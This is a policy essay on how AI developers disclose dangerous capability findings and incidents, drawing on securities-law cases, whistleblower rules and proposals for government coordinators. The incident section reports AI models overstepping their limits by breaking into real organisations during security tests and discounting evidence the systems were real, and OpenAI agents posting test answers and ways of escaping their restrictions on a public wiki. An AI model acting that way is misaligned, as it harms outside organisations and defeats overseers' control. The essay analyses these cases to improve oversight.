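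Too many notices may also lead people to ignore them. In 2016, RAND researchers published a survey of how American adults responded to data breach notices. About a quarter remembered receiving one in the previous year, and 44% of those people already knew about the breach. Only 11% stopped dealing with the company, but 62% accepted offers of free credit monitoring. This suggests that people respond to notices that offer something easy and useful. But people who had thrown a notice away unread may not have remembered it, so the survey probably understates how often people ignore notices.

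When a developer discloses that its model has crossed a capability threshold, most people can't respond with a step as simple as changing a password. But if the model could help design a pathogen, a health agency could prepare for an outbreak, and a company that sells synthetic DNA could screen its orders more carefully. The benefit of disclosure therefore depends heavily on who receives the report.

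### The AI test incidents of 2026

The break-ins that came to light in 2026 were incidents rather than threshold findings, but they show how long AI developers took to tell outsiders bad news. Most of the break-ins involved Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. It gave models "capture the flag" exercises that required them to break into fictional companies' systems and retrieve a piece of information. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and some models attacked real organisations.

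The table separates the time it took to notice an incident from the time the developer then took to disclose it.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Time between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Six days |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | September | A few weeks |
| Meta | Probably May | Late July | 5 August | One to two weeks |
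| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | About seven weeks |

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It found three incidents within a day and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. In the most serious, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

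Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had noticed the intrusions. Without Anthropic's message, they might have kept using passwords and keys that a model had copied into its test records, though there is no public evidence that anyone misused the data before the organisations were told.

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case, used credentials from a public code repository in the other two, and stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google said it had contacted the companies. According to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026), Google did not think the break-ins required public disclosure and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal had reported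 them.

Meta also confirmed its incident after a press report, this one by The Information (Fortune, 2026). A reporter on the public radio station WUWM (2026) called the company's statement "very brief and vague". *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the Irregular incidents to May, but Anthropic's began in other months, so the date for Meta's is uncertain.

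Irregular told the developers in late July that their incidents had a common cause, but the public heard about them one company at a time. As Constantin points out, people could easily have mistaken one supplier's error for four separate losses of control. A joint statement in August would have informed the public more accurately. It probably would not have prevented further break-ins through Irregular's systems, because Irregular had fixed the known problems weeks before Google's confirmation.

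The most harmful delay came before anyone had noticed a problem. Anthropic's earliest known incident was in January, three months before the next. If staff had discovered the open internet connection then and warned Irregular, the later break-ins might not have happened. Nobody seems to have concealed the January incident, so a duty to check test records promptly might have helped where a duty to disclose known incidents would not.

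OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face did more good than any of the later ones because it gave Anthropic a reason to look for problems of its own. This is the best evidence so far that openness at one AI developer can reveal a danger at another. OpenAI might have had a similar effect if it had spoken sooner about an earlier episode. From 24 May, its agents wrote thousands of posts on a disused German wiki, sharing test answers and ways of escaping their restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's own network first appeared on the wiki on 21 June and that the posts stopped the next day. The public learned of the episode from outside researchers on 4 September, almost 11 weeks later.

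OpenAI said it had treated such behaviour as a research question rather than a security problem. A prompt announcement in June might have led other developers to examine their agents a month before the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI to look harder at its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, five days after the posts stopped, and staff let the test continue. But an announcement could just as easily have attracted little notice, so the claim that it would have prevented the attack is speculative.

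Anthropic's quick disclosure of its three incidents also left readers with a partly wrong explanation for about six weeks, though they had the basic facts and the affected organisations could act on those. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew much of that account. Further analysis suggested that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real, and that one of them would often have carried on even with clearer warnings. The company said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

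After Meta's confirmation, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter calling for federal "disclosure obligations for frontier model evaluations" and warning that a more capable model could compromise critical infrastructure. The warning is reasonable, but the incidents are stronger evidence for testing standards than for disclosure rules. A properly isolated test environment would have prevented all the Irregular break-ins, whatever the developers later told the public.

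### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

OpenAI kept a security failure private for more than a year. In early 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems in which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but the public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024, from the New York Times.

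According to the newspaper, the executives decided not to announce the hack because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they did not tell the FBI either. Some employees worried that a country such as China could steal the company's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, wrote a memo to the board saying that OpenAI was not doing enough to prevent this. The company later fired him. He said the memo had been a factor, which OpenAI denied.

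No public evidence shows that the 15 months of silence hurt anyone. A report to the FBI might have let investigators check the executives' belief about who the hacker was, and an announcement might have prompted rival developers to check their own messaging systems. These are sensible reasons to report such an intrusion, but they are guesses about what others would have done with the news. California's current law would probably not require a developer to report a similar intrusion, because the hacker did not obtain a model's weights and nobody was hurt.

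### Why no known harm comes from a hidden threshold finding

No one is publicly known to have been harmed because a developer kept a threshold finding secret. In the closest example, developers privately reported cryptographic weaknesses to the US government in 2026, and those weaknesses have not led to any known attack. This is a gap in the argument for a disclosure duty, and the GM and DuPont cases support that argument only by analogy.

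But such a case would be hard to detect. An investigator would first have to discover that the finding existed, although only the developer has the test results. The investigator would then have to show that an attacker used that model, which the attacker would want to hide. Finally, the investigator would have to show that an agency or company would probably have stopped the attack if it had known about the finding. Even GM's critics, who had crash reports and could buy the faulty switches, took years to connect the defect to the deaths.

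The most serious harms would also be rare. Suppose developers had concealed 20 threshold findings, each with a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe. The chance that none of them would have done so is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so an outside observer would most likely see no catastrophe, just as if the developers had concealed nothing. The numbers are invented, but they show why a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that concealment is safe.

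Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers need not wait for observed harm, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching it explode. The comparison overstates the certainty of AI forecasts, because physicists understand a bomb far better than evaluators understand what an attacker could do with a model. It better supports a minor precaution, such as a confidential report to an agency, than a major one, such as stopping a release.

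The evidence against GM and DuPont came to light largely because people sued. Melton's family could have a switch taken apart, and Bilott could demand DuPont's internal documents in court because his client's cattle had died. People put at risk by a concealed capability have no injury to sue over until somebody uses it. If an attack happened years later, the developer might already have deleted the model and the test records.

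## How disclosure failures are punished

Securities law can punish a company for concealing a danger before the danger has injured anyone. The SEC can bring a case even if nobody has lost money, and investors can sue if the truth comes out and the share price falls. The main legal actions against a listed developer differ in who can bring them and what whoever brings them must prove.

| Route | Who can use it | Misleading statement needed? | State of mind | Investor loss needed? |
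|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements | SEC | Yes | Negligence is enough for some charges | No |
| Weak disclosure controls | SEC | No | None | No |
| Class action under Rule 10b-5 | Investors | Yes | Intent or recklessness | Yes |
| Section 11 (registration statements) | Buyers of the registered shares | Yes, or the omission of a required fact | None for the company | Yes |

### Misleading statements

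In December 2014, Russian hackers stole usernames, encrypted passwords and other data for hundreds of millions of Yahoo accounts. Yahoo's security team knew within days. The SEC (2018) found that senior managers and company lawyers also learned of the theft, but did not properly consider whether to tell investors and did not inform Yahoo's auditors or outside lawyers. Yahoo's reports continued to describe data breaches only as a risk.

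Yahoo disclosed the theft in September 2016, 21 months later, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. It had also omitted the breach when it told Verizon about past exposures of users' data, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Issues $35 Million Fine For Alleged Failure To Disclose Data Breach*. In April 2018 the company, by then called Altaba, agreed to pay $35 million without admitting or denying the findings. The fraud charges required proof only of negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. An SEC official said the agency did not "second-guess good faith exercises of judgment", but that Yahoo's response was poor enough to justify a case.

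In October 2024 the SEC charged four technology companies with making misleading disclosures about another Russian hacking operation. The hackers had put malicious code into an update of SolarWinds' Orion software and used it to reach SolarWinds' customers. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* explains that Unisys and Check Point kept describing intrusions in generic or hypothetical terms after they knew hackers had got in, while Avaya and Mimecast admitted an intrusion but left out important details. Avaya disclosed access to a "limited number" of email messages but not to 145 other files, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

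Unisys paid $4 million and three other companies paid about $1 million each after the SEC charged them with misleading cyber disclosures, according to the SEC announcement reproduced in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Dissent, 2024). An AI developer could make the same mistake as Avaya and Mimecast, two of the companies charged, by reporting "some progress" on biology tests when its evaluators had reached a much firmer conclusion.

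The SEC has also punished companies for hiding physical dangers. In November 2018, a month after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". An internal review had already concluded that the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, posed an "airplane safety issue", and Boeing had begun to redesign it. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. Six weeks later the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said there had been no gap in the certification process, although he knew of information that suggested otherwise. Boeing settled for $200 million and Muilenburg for $1 million. The SEC (2022) again alleged only negligence.

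Boeing's internal review resembles a threshold finding, since the company had identified a danger and started work on a remedy before telling the public. But the SEC's case depended on Boeing's reassurances about the plane's safety, and it would have been much weaker if Boeing had said nothing on the subject.

Vale, a Brazilian mining company, assured investors in its sustainability reports that all its dams had stability certificates. In January 2019 its dam at Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that the dam had fallen short of international safety standards for years. Vale agreed in March 2023 to pay $55.9 million, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). Of this, $25 million was a penalty and the rest was disgorgement (the repayment of improper gains) and interest. The SEC stopped pursuing its claims of intentional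 fraud as part of the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023).

The Vale case suggests that the SEC could treat a false reassurance in an AI developer's safety framework or Risk Report as a statement to the market, even though these documents, like sustainability reports, are not written only for investors.

### Weak disclosure controls

SEC Rule 13a-15(a) requires listed companies to maintain disclosure controls, the internal procedures that bring important facts to the people who decide what to disclose. A company can break this rule without misleading anyone.

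First American, which handles property sales, learned from a journalist on 24 May 2019 that one of its applications exposed more than 800 million document images, some with social security numbers. It issued a statement that evening and filed a Form 8-K four days later. The executives responsible for these statements did not know that security staff had found the flaw several months earlier and had failed to fix it on the schedule company policy required. The SEC (2021) charged First American only with weak disclosure controls, and the company paid $487,616.

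The SEC went further in October 2023, when it sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. The SEC alleged that the company had exaggerated its security, understated known risks, filed an incomplete report about the Orion attack, and lacked adequate disclosure controls and internal accounting controls (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, *SolarWinds Dismissed*, 2025).

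In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of these claims. He held that internal accounting controls exist to keep a company's financial transactions accurate, so the SEC could not use that requirement to punish weak computer security. He also dismissed the disclosure-controls claim because he did not think two misclassified incidents at SolarWinds showed "systemic deficiencies". A company with a reasonable procedure therefore does not break the rule each time an employee misjudges something.

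In the SEC's case against SolarWinds, the judge let the agency pursue only its claims about the security statement on the company's website. That statement described the company's passwords and access controls. He dismissed the claims about blog posts, press releases and podcasts because he considered the statements in them puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

The remaining claims then weakened. In April 2025 the SEC conceded that SolarWinds had followed several practices described in the statement, including enforcing password rules. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* adds that Brown had not drafted the statement, and that SolarWinds had published it for customers almost a year before the company had any public investors. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case permanently. Its notice,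 *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says the decision was an exercise of discretion and does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases.

SolarWinds is the only one of these cases in which a judge ruled on the disclosure-controls theory, and the SEC lost. Yahoo, First American and Unisys settled similar charges. The SEC's theory still seems sound against a company that has no way to pass test results to its executives, but weak against one that has a sensible procedure and misfiled a result.

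### Suits by investors

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must prove more than the SEC does. Besides a false or half-true statement about something material, they must show that the company meant to deceive or was reckless. A 1995 statute requires their complaint to state facts supporting a "strong inference" of that intent or recklessness, usually before they can demand any of the company's documents. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that the inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

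Reliance is easier to prove. Hardly any investors read a system card before buying shares, but *Basic*, the merger case, lets a court presume that the share price reflects public statements and that buyers relied on that price. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

Investors must also prove that the deception caused their loss, as the Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005). They usually point to a fall in the share price when the truth emerged. This could be difficult with a threshold finding, since the good and bad news in it might have opposite effects on the price and cancel out. If the finding never comes out, investors will not know they have a reason to sue.

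Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, count 15 securities suits about AI in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. Many accuse companies of exaggerating what their AI can do, whereas a developer that hid a threshold finding would have understated it. But three rulings from 2025 suggest how judges might treat developers' statements:

- A federal judge in Michigan dismissed claims that General Motors had misled investors by calling its Cruise cars "fully driverless", but not claims about "Level 4 autonomy". An engineering standard defines that term, and he could not tell so early in the case whether the cars met it.
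- A federal judge in California dismissed a suit against the software company GitLab, partly because it had used phrases such as "we believe". Three former employees had complained about the product without naming a feature that fell short.
- The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over Tesla's self-driving technology. Tesla had warned that the technology was complex and constantly changing, which made it harder to infer that missed deadlines were fraud.

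"Below the Critical threshold" resembles "Level 4 autonomy" because it has a technical definition, which the developer's safety framework provides. A lawsuit over such a specific claim might therefore survive longer than one over a promise to develop AI safely. Pao and colleagues expect companies to respond to such rulings with broader and less precise descriptions, which would make safety reports less useful.

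Some investors do recover large sums. In 2024, Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle the suit over the flaw in Google+, ten times what Yahoo paid the SEC.

Section 11 doesn't require buyers to prove intent, and it sets how much they can recover. Suppose a developer sells shares at $80 in an IPO, and its registration statement wrongly says that no model has crossed a threshold. Buyers who sue when the shares are worth $60 could recover up to $20 a share, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. Directors and the banks that sell the shares (underwriters) can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Buyers must sue within three years of the offering, even if the company hid the finding.

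### Whether the penalties deter

The SEC's penalties are small relative to the size of the companies that pay them. The figures below compare the penalties with the price Verizon paid for Yahoo's business (Associated Press, *Ex Yahoo paying 35M to settle SEC charges*), Boeing's revenue in the second quarter of 2022 (Dallas Express), and the fall in Vale's market value after its dam collapsed (Securities Enforcement Empirical Database, run by New York University and a consultancy).

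| Company | Paid to the SEC | Comparison | Payment as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | $35 million | Sale price of $4.48 billion | 0.8% |
| Boeing | $200 million | Quarterly revenue of nearly $17 billion | 1.2% |
| Vale | $55.9 million | Fall in market value of more than $4 billion | Less than 1.4% |

Boeing's payment was a little more than a day's revenue. First American paid about six hundredths of a cent for each exposed image.

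A better test is whether the penalty exceeds what the company stood to gain by waiting. When Yahoo finally disclosed the breach, Verizon cut its offer by $350 million. If Yahoo had hidden the breach until the sale closed, it might have kept that money, and the SEC's penalty would have taken back only a tenth of it.

The hypothetical developer in the materiality example faced an expected cost of $6 billion from a delayed release. Suppose it could avoid that cost by hiding the finding, with a 25% chance of getting caught. A penalty as large as Boeing's would have an expected cost of $50 million, less than 1% of the gain. To cancel out the gain, the penalty would have to be $24 billion, about 70 times all the civil penalties the SEC obtained in fiscal year 2026. Adding SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly change this calculation.

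Companies also fear lawsuits and falling share prices. Yahoo lost nearly $1.3 billion in market value when it disclosed the breach, far more than the penalty. But investors were reacting at least partly to the breach itself, and would probably have sold shares even if Yahoo had announced it promptly. A fall in share price gives a company a reason to disclose sooner only to the extent that concealment makes the fall larger.

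A company's shareholders ultimately pay its penalties, and some of them may be the people it misled. Penalizing executives avoids this and may be a stronger deterrent, since executives make the decisions. But it can also make staff reluctant to look for problems or record them. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that many companies and security chiefs worried that the case against Brown would discourage security teams from looking for weaknesses. AI evaluators might likewise run fewer tests or write less down if their doubts could later become evidence against them.

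### Hindsight and punishing victims

Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the October 2024 settlements. They argued that the majority was using hindsight to second-guess the four companies' disclosures, and that the missing details were not material. A few months earlier, they had complained that the SEC was stretching the law to punish the victim of a cyberattack, the printing company R.R. Donnelley.

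The SEC charged the four companies over what they told investors after they were hacked, which they controlled. This weakens the objection that the penalties punish victims, though a hacked company has already paid for repairs and lost customers. The objection is weaker still for a threshold finding, because no criminal was involved and the developer trained the model, chose the tests and hoped to profit from it.

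Hindsight is a more serious worry for AI developers. After an attack, an ambiguous test score from the previous year would look like an obvious warning, even if dozens of similar scores had led to nothing. Judge Engelmayer assessed SolarWinds' report on the Orion attack by what the company knew while it was still investigating. A court could do the same for a developer that kept dated records of its results, its evaluators' disagreements and its reasons for doubting a finding.

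### What the SEC is pursuing now

The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September, down from 583 two years earlier (SEC, 2026). *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that the agency began 16 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries, 71% fewer than the year before and the lowest number since records began in fiscal year 2010. The median settlement was $1 million, and 37% of the defendants that settled paid nothing.

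Under the current administration, the SEC had also dropped three inherited cases against public companies or their subsidiaries by the spring of 2026, after dropping none in at least the previous 16 years, according to Gilley, Lazur and Schweitzer's *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026*. King & Spalding's *SEC Enforcement Under the Current Administration* explains that the agency has criticised some of its earlier cases as poorly grounded in securities law and now concentrates on fraud and direct harm to investors.

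The SEC could still act against an AI developer under these priorities. Half of the 16 actions involved companies' reports and disclosures, and in August the SEC created a unit for accounting and financial reporting fraud. Brattle's *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026) describes the new unit as a sign that the agency is not abandoning such cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) suggests that the SEC's leaders want staff to open more cases that fit their priorities.

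A knowingly false statement that cost investors billions would fit them well, but poor procedures for reporting test results to management would not on their own, especially if the developer's share price had not moved. The SEC also has little experience with AI disclosures by large companies. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) found 23 AI-related actions by the agency in federal court since 2000. Only three were against public companies, all of them small.

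Enforcement priorities can change before the deadline for bringing a case. The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so an administration that takes office in January 2029 could still pursue one for a false statement made in December 2026. State officials can also act. New York's Martin Act, for example, lets the attorney general bring a securities fraud case without proving intent.

### How concealment comes to light

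Most of the dangers in these cases became public through an outside event. A journalist contacted First American, two Boeing planes crashed, and Vale's dam collapsed. A concealed threshold finding may have no effects that outsiders could notice, so enforcement would depend mainly on employees reporting it.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. In fiscal year 2026, the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, an average of about $2.4 million, according to WilmerHale. But many disclosure cases are too small to qualify. The SEC's penalties against First American, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast were each too small on their own to qualify a whistleblower for an award, and so was the median settlement in 2026.

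Since 2011, the SEC's Rule 21F-17 has also banned anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid a $225,000 penalty for making departing employees waive their right to whistleblower awards.

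OpenAI faced a similar accusation in July 2024, when whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate its staff agreements. According to the Washington Post, they said the agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit agreements. Two months earlier, reporters had revealed that departing staff risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign such terms. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint.

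The SEC's programme lets employees report only possible breaches of securities law, and a dangerous model is not in itself a breach. SB 53 partly fills this gap. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that any employee may report a violation of the act, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk, to the authorities. Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act.

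SB 53 protects an evaluator who tells the state about a dangerous finding, but does not require the company to report it promptly. LawAI criticises this arrangement for placing the responsibility on a poorly defined group of employees. The law does not protect contractors or outside testing companies, although developers often rely on both to run safety tests.

An evaluator would also have to judge whether the danger was large enough to count as a catastrophic risk under the act. Cyber findings are especially uncertain, because the definition excludes attacks that a person directs, and a model that can attack systems by itself could also help a person attack them.

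The state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, but employees can also sue for damages, and the law makes their case easier to prove. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whoever made a report monthly updates, and tell the board about reports every quarter. These requirements may be the most useful part of the law when managers have ignored a finding, because evaluators can bring it to the board's attention without going through those managers.

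### A finding that never left the evaluation team

Suppose evaluators at a listed developer conclude that a model has crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Their manager wants more tests and tells nobody else. Three months later the chief executive, who has heard nothing, says in a quarterly report that none of the company's models has crossed the threshold.

A class action under Rule 10b-5 would probably fail if the executives who approved a quarterly report didn't know that its statement about capability thresholds was false, because courts usually consider what the people who made or approved a statement knew. The SEC could more easily bring a negligence case if the company was selling shares, since a careful executive would have asked the evaluators before approving the report. Section 11 would apply only if the false statement was in a registration statement. If the report had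 not mentioned thresholds, there might be no misleading statement.

The disclosure-controls theory fits best. As at First American, technical staff knew something important and the people responsible for public statements did not. The SEC would not have to prove that anyone lied or that the share price fell. But after *SolarWinds* it would need evidence of a faulty system, such as having no rule on which results evaluators must report and to whom. One manager's bad decision might not be enough. The finding must also be relevant to the company's reports to investors. Private investors cannot sue under this rule.

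Shareholders might instead sue the directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee a central risk. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed such a suit against Boeing's directors to proceed because the shareholders had alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring aircraft safety. Insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle it. Shareholders can also sue the directors of a private Delaware company this way. In either case they must show that the directors acted in bad faith, which is hard if the board had set up a reporting system and it failed.

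A developer could protect itself from both theories by requiring evaluators to send serious results to executives and the board. The executives might still lawfully decide to tell nobody outside the company. But they could no longer claim ignorance, so a later assurance that no model had crossed the threshold would expose them to a claim of intentional fraud.

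## Who should be told, and proposals for a capability report

A developer whose evaluators have reported a threshold finding to the board must still decide whom to tell outside the company. Investors should all learn the news publicly and at the same time, because anyone who hears early can trade at the others' expense. A government agency can keep secrets, so it can receive test details that nobody should publish. Other developers need a warning so they can check their own models for the same ability. Companies that could unknowingly help an attacker, such as makers of synthetic DNA, need to know what to look for. The public needs enough information to judge whether the developer and the agency are doing their jobs.

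The right trigger and deadline also depend on the recipient, since a developer can give an agency a provisional result and delay the public report until after a second test.

### Telling some people before the market

Listed companies in the US must follow Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which restricts selective disclosure. In the 1990s, some companies warned analysts and large investors about poor earnings before telling everyone else. In *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which introduced the rule, the SEC also expressed concern that managers were using such information to reward analysts who wrote favourable reports.

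The current eCFR text of *General rule regarding selective disclosure* requires a company that intentionally gives certain people material non-public information about itself to publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish promptly. The rule covers disclosures to brokers, investment advisers and managers, investment funds, and shareholders who could foreseeably trade on the information. It exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential.

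The SEC originally proposed a rule covering disclosures to anyone outside the company, but narrowed it after commenters objected that it would interfere with ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers and regulators. The SEC wrote that the final version should not interfere with "communications to government agencies".

A listed developer can therefore brief a government before the market, and it can brief many partners too. Suppose it finds that a model can attack the control systems of power stations, and considers the finding material. Before announcing it, the developer wants to speak to four organisations:

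- **CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.** Regulation FD does not apply.
- **A power company that owns none of the developer's shares.** Regulation FD does not apply.
- **A cloud provider that owns some of the developer's shares.** The developer should get a confidentiality agreement first, in case the provider could foreseeably trade.
- **A hedge fund.** The developer must get a confidentiality agreement or publish the finding at the same time.

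The agreement does not have to include a separate promise not to trade, according to SEC staff guidance reproduced in PwC's *Section 101. Rule 100*. A developer would be wise to ask for one anyway, because a recipient who trades may still break insider trading law.

Some companies wrongly believed they could not discuss a cyberattack beyond what they had written in their Form 8-K. In *Selective Disclosure of Information Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents*, Gerding (2024), who then ran the SEC division that oversees company filings, explained that they could also tell customers, suppliers and other companies at risk from the same attacker. He encouraged them to work with the FBI and CISA as early as possible, even before deciding whether the attack was material. His statement has no legal force, but the same reasoning would let a developer call an agency on the day of a first high test score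 without conceding that the score was material.

Regulation FD covers only information about the disclosing company or its securities, not news that moves other prices, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that moved Bitcoin's price. A developer that discloses in stages should therefore make the people it briefs promise not to trade in anything the news might affect.

### A government coordinator

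*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adapts the procedure that security researchers use for software flaws. Dual-use capabilities are those that could help both attackers and defenders. Developers, outside evaluators and whistleblowers would report them to a coordinator inside the US government. Before the public heard about them, the coordinator would pass serious reports to the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger. Under the proposal, Congress would require developers of the most advanced models to report.

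It illustrates the idea with a scenario much like the later Astra case. Partway through training, a developer finds that a model can attack critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. Agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses, so when a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

A year now looks optimistic, since some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If they are right, a developer that waited for its next quarterly summary under SB 53 could use up almost all of that time before any official heard of the finding.

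The proposal leaves the deadline to Congress but cites two precedents from cybersecurity. A 2022 law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report attacks to CISA, and federal agencies have one hour. The proposal estimates that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Most of the reports would come from five to ten companies.

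President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order never required companies to run particular tests or report particular abilities.

Hastings-Woodhouse was writing about a hypothetical AI project run by the US government, but some of the advice would suit private developers. The level of ability that triggers a report should be well below the level that triggers a pause, so that decision-makers have time to think. Reports should be due when a model shows a listed ability, and also at regular intervals and after large increases in computing power. A developer that avoided concluding that its model had a listed ability would then still have to report something.

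### Warning other developers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal that developers share some safety information with competitors as well as governments. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and safeguards, including evidence of dangerous capabilities. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of how a developer trains its models. A developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own.

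OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to discover three break-ins by its own models, which suggests that such warnings can be valuable. But the proposal goes further than a warning requires. The biology information it would share with competitors includes the results of tests of whether a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. A thief would then need to break into only the least secure participant to get them. Other developers could look for the same danger if they knew the kind of ability and the test that revealed it, without seeing the model's answers.

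*Coordinated Disclosure* reports that developers hesitate to disclose because they worry about leaks of intellectual property and about whether sharing test results with competitors would break antitrust law. A government coordinator could reduce both problems by writing its own warning and leaving out the developer's name, though readers might guess the name because so few companies work at the frontier.

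Kolt and colleagues leave open whether a developer's duty to report should begin a set number of days before release or when a model reaches a capability threshold, and note that the threshold may be harder to define. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. For a compulsory one, they suggest penalties for false reports and legal protection for developers that report honestly.

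### Reporting on internal deployment

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what a report should contain. It covers models that developers use internally for sensitive work, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining important systems, even if outsiders can also use the models.

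| Category | Example of what to disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Whether internal models are far better at cyberattacks than public ones | Outsiders can spot sudden jumps in ability | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | How long models work without human direction | Outsiders can estimate how much damage an accident could do | Competitors learn the company's methods |
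| Safety mitigations | Whether staff have tested if a model can fool its monitors | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or misaligned models, learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Who may use the models, and for what | Outsiders can check that someone is overseeing them | Developers may examine themselves less closely to avoid bad news |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They propose that developers report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. This schedule fits the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires and New York's RAISE Act will require.

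For developers that cannot disclose everything, the paper lists four priorities: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards apply, which worrying behaviours staff watch for and how they would respond, and how much of the work on training systems a human expert reviews. The first would cover a finding like the one about Astra. But a finding alone might not count as a significant change in use, in which case the developer could wait up to 90 days to disclose it. The paper leaves "significant change" for others to define. It also mentions a proposal to require an update whenever new facts undermine the developer's published argument that its internal use is safe, which would be a better trigger for disclosing a threshold finding.

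The paper also argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published safety frameworks create a record that regulators can later check. This seems too optimistic, since a record deters lies only if somebody learns the truth. Giving outsiders direct access to the models is a stronger check. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint report on the risks of internal deployment.

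### Telling investors about AI

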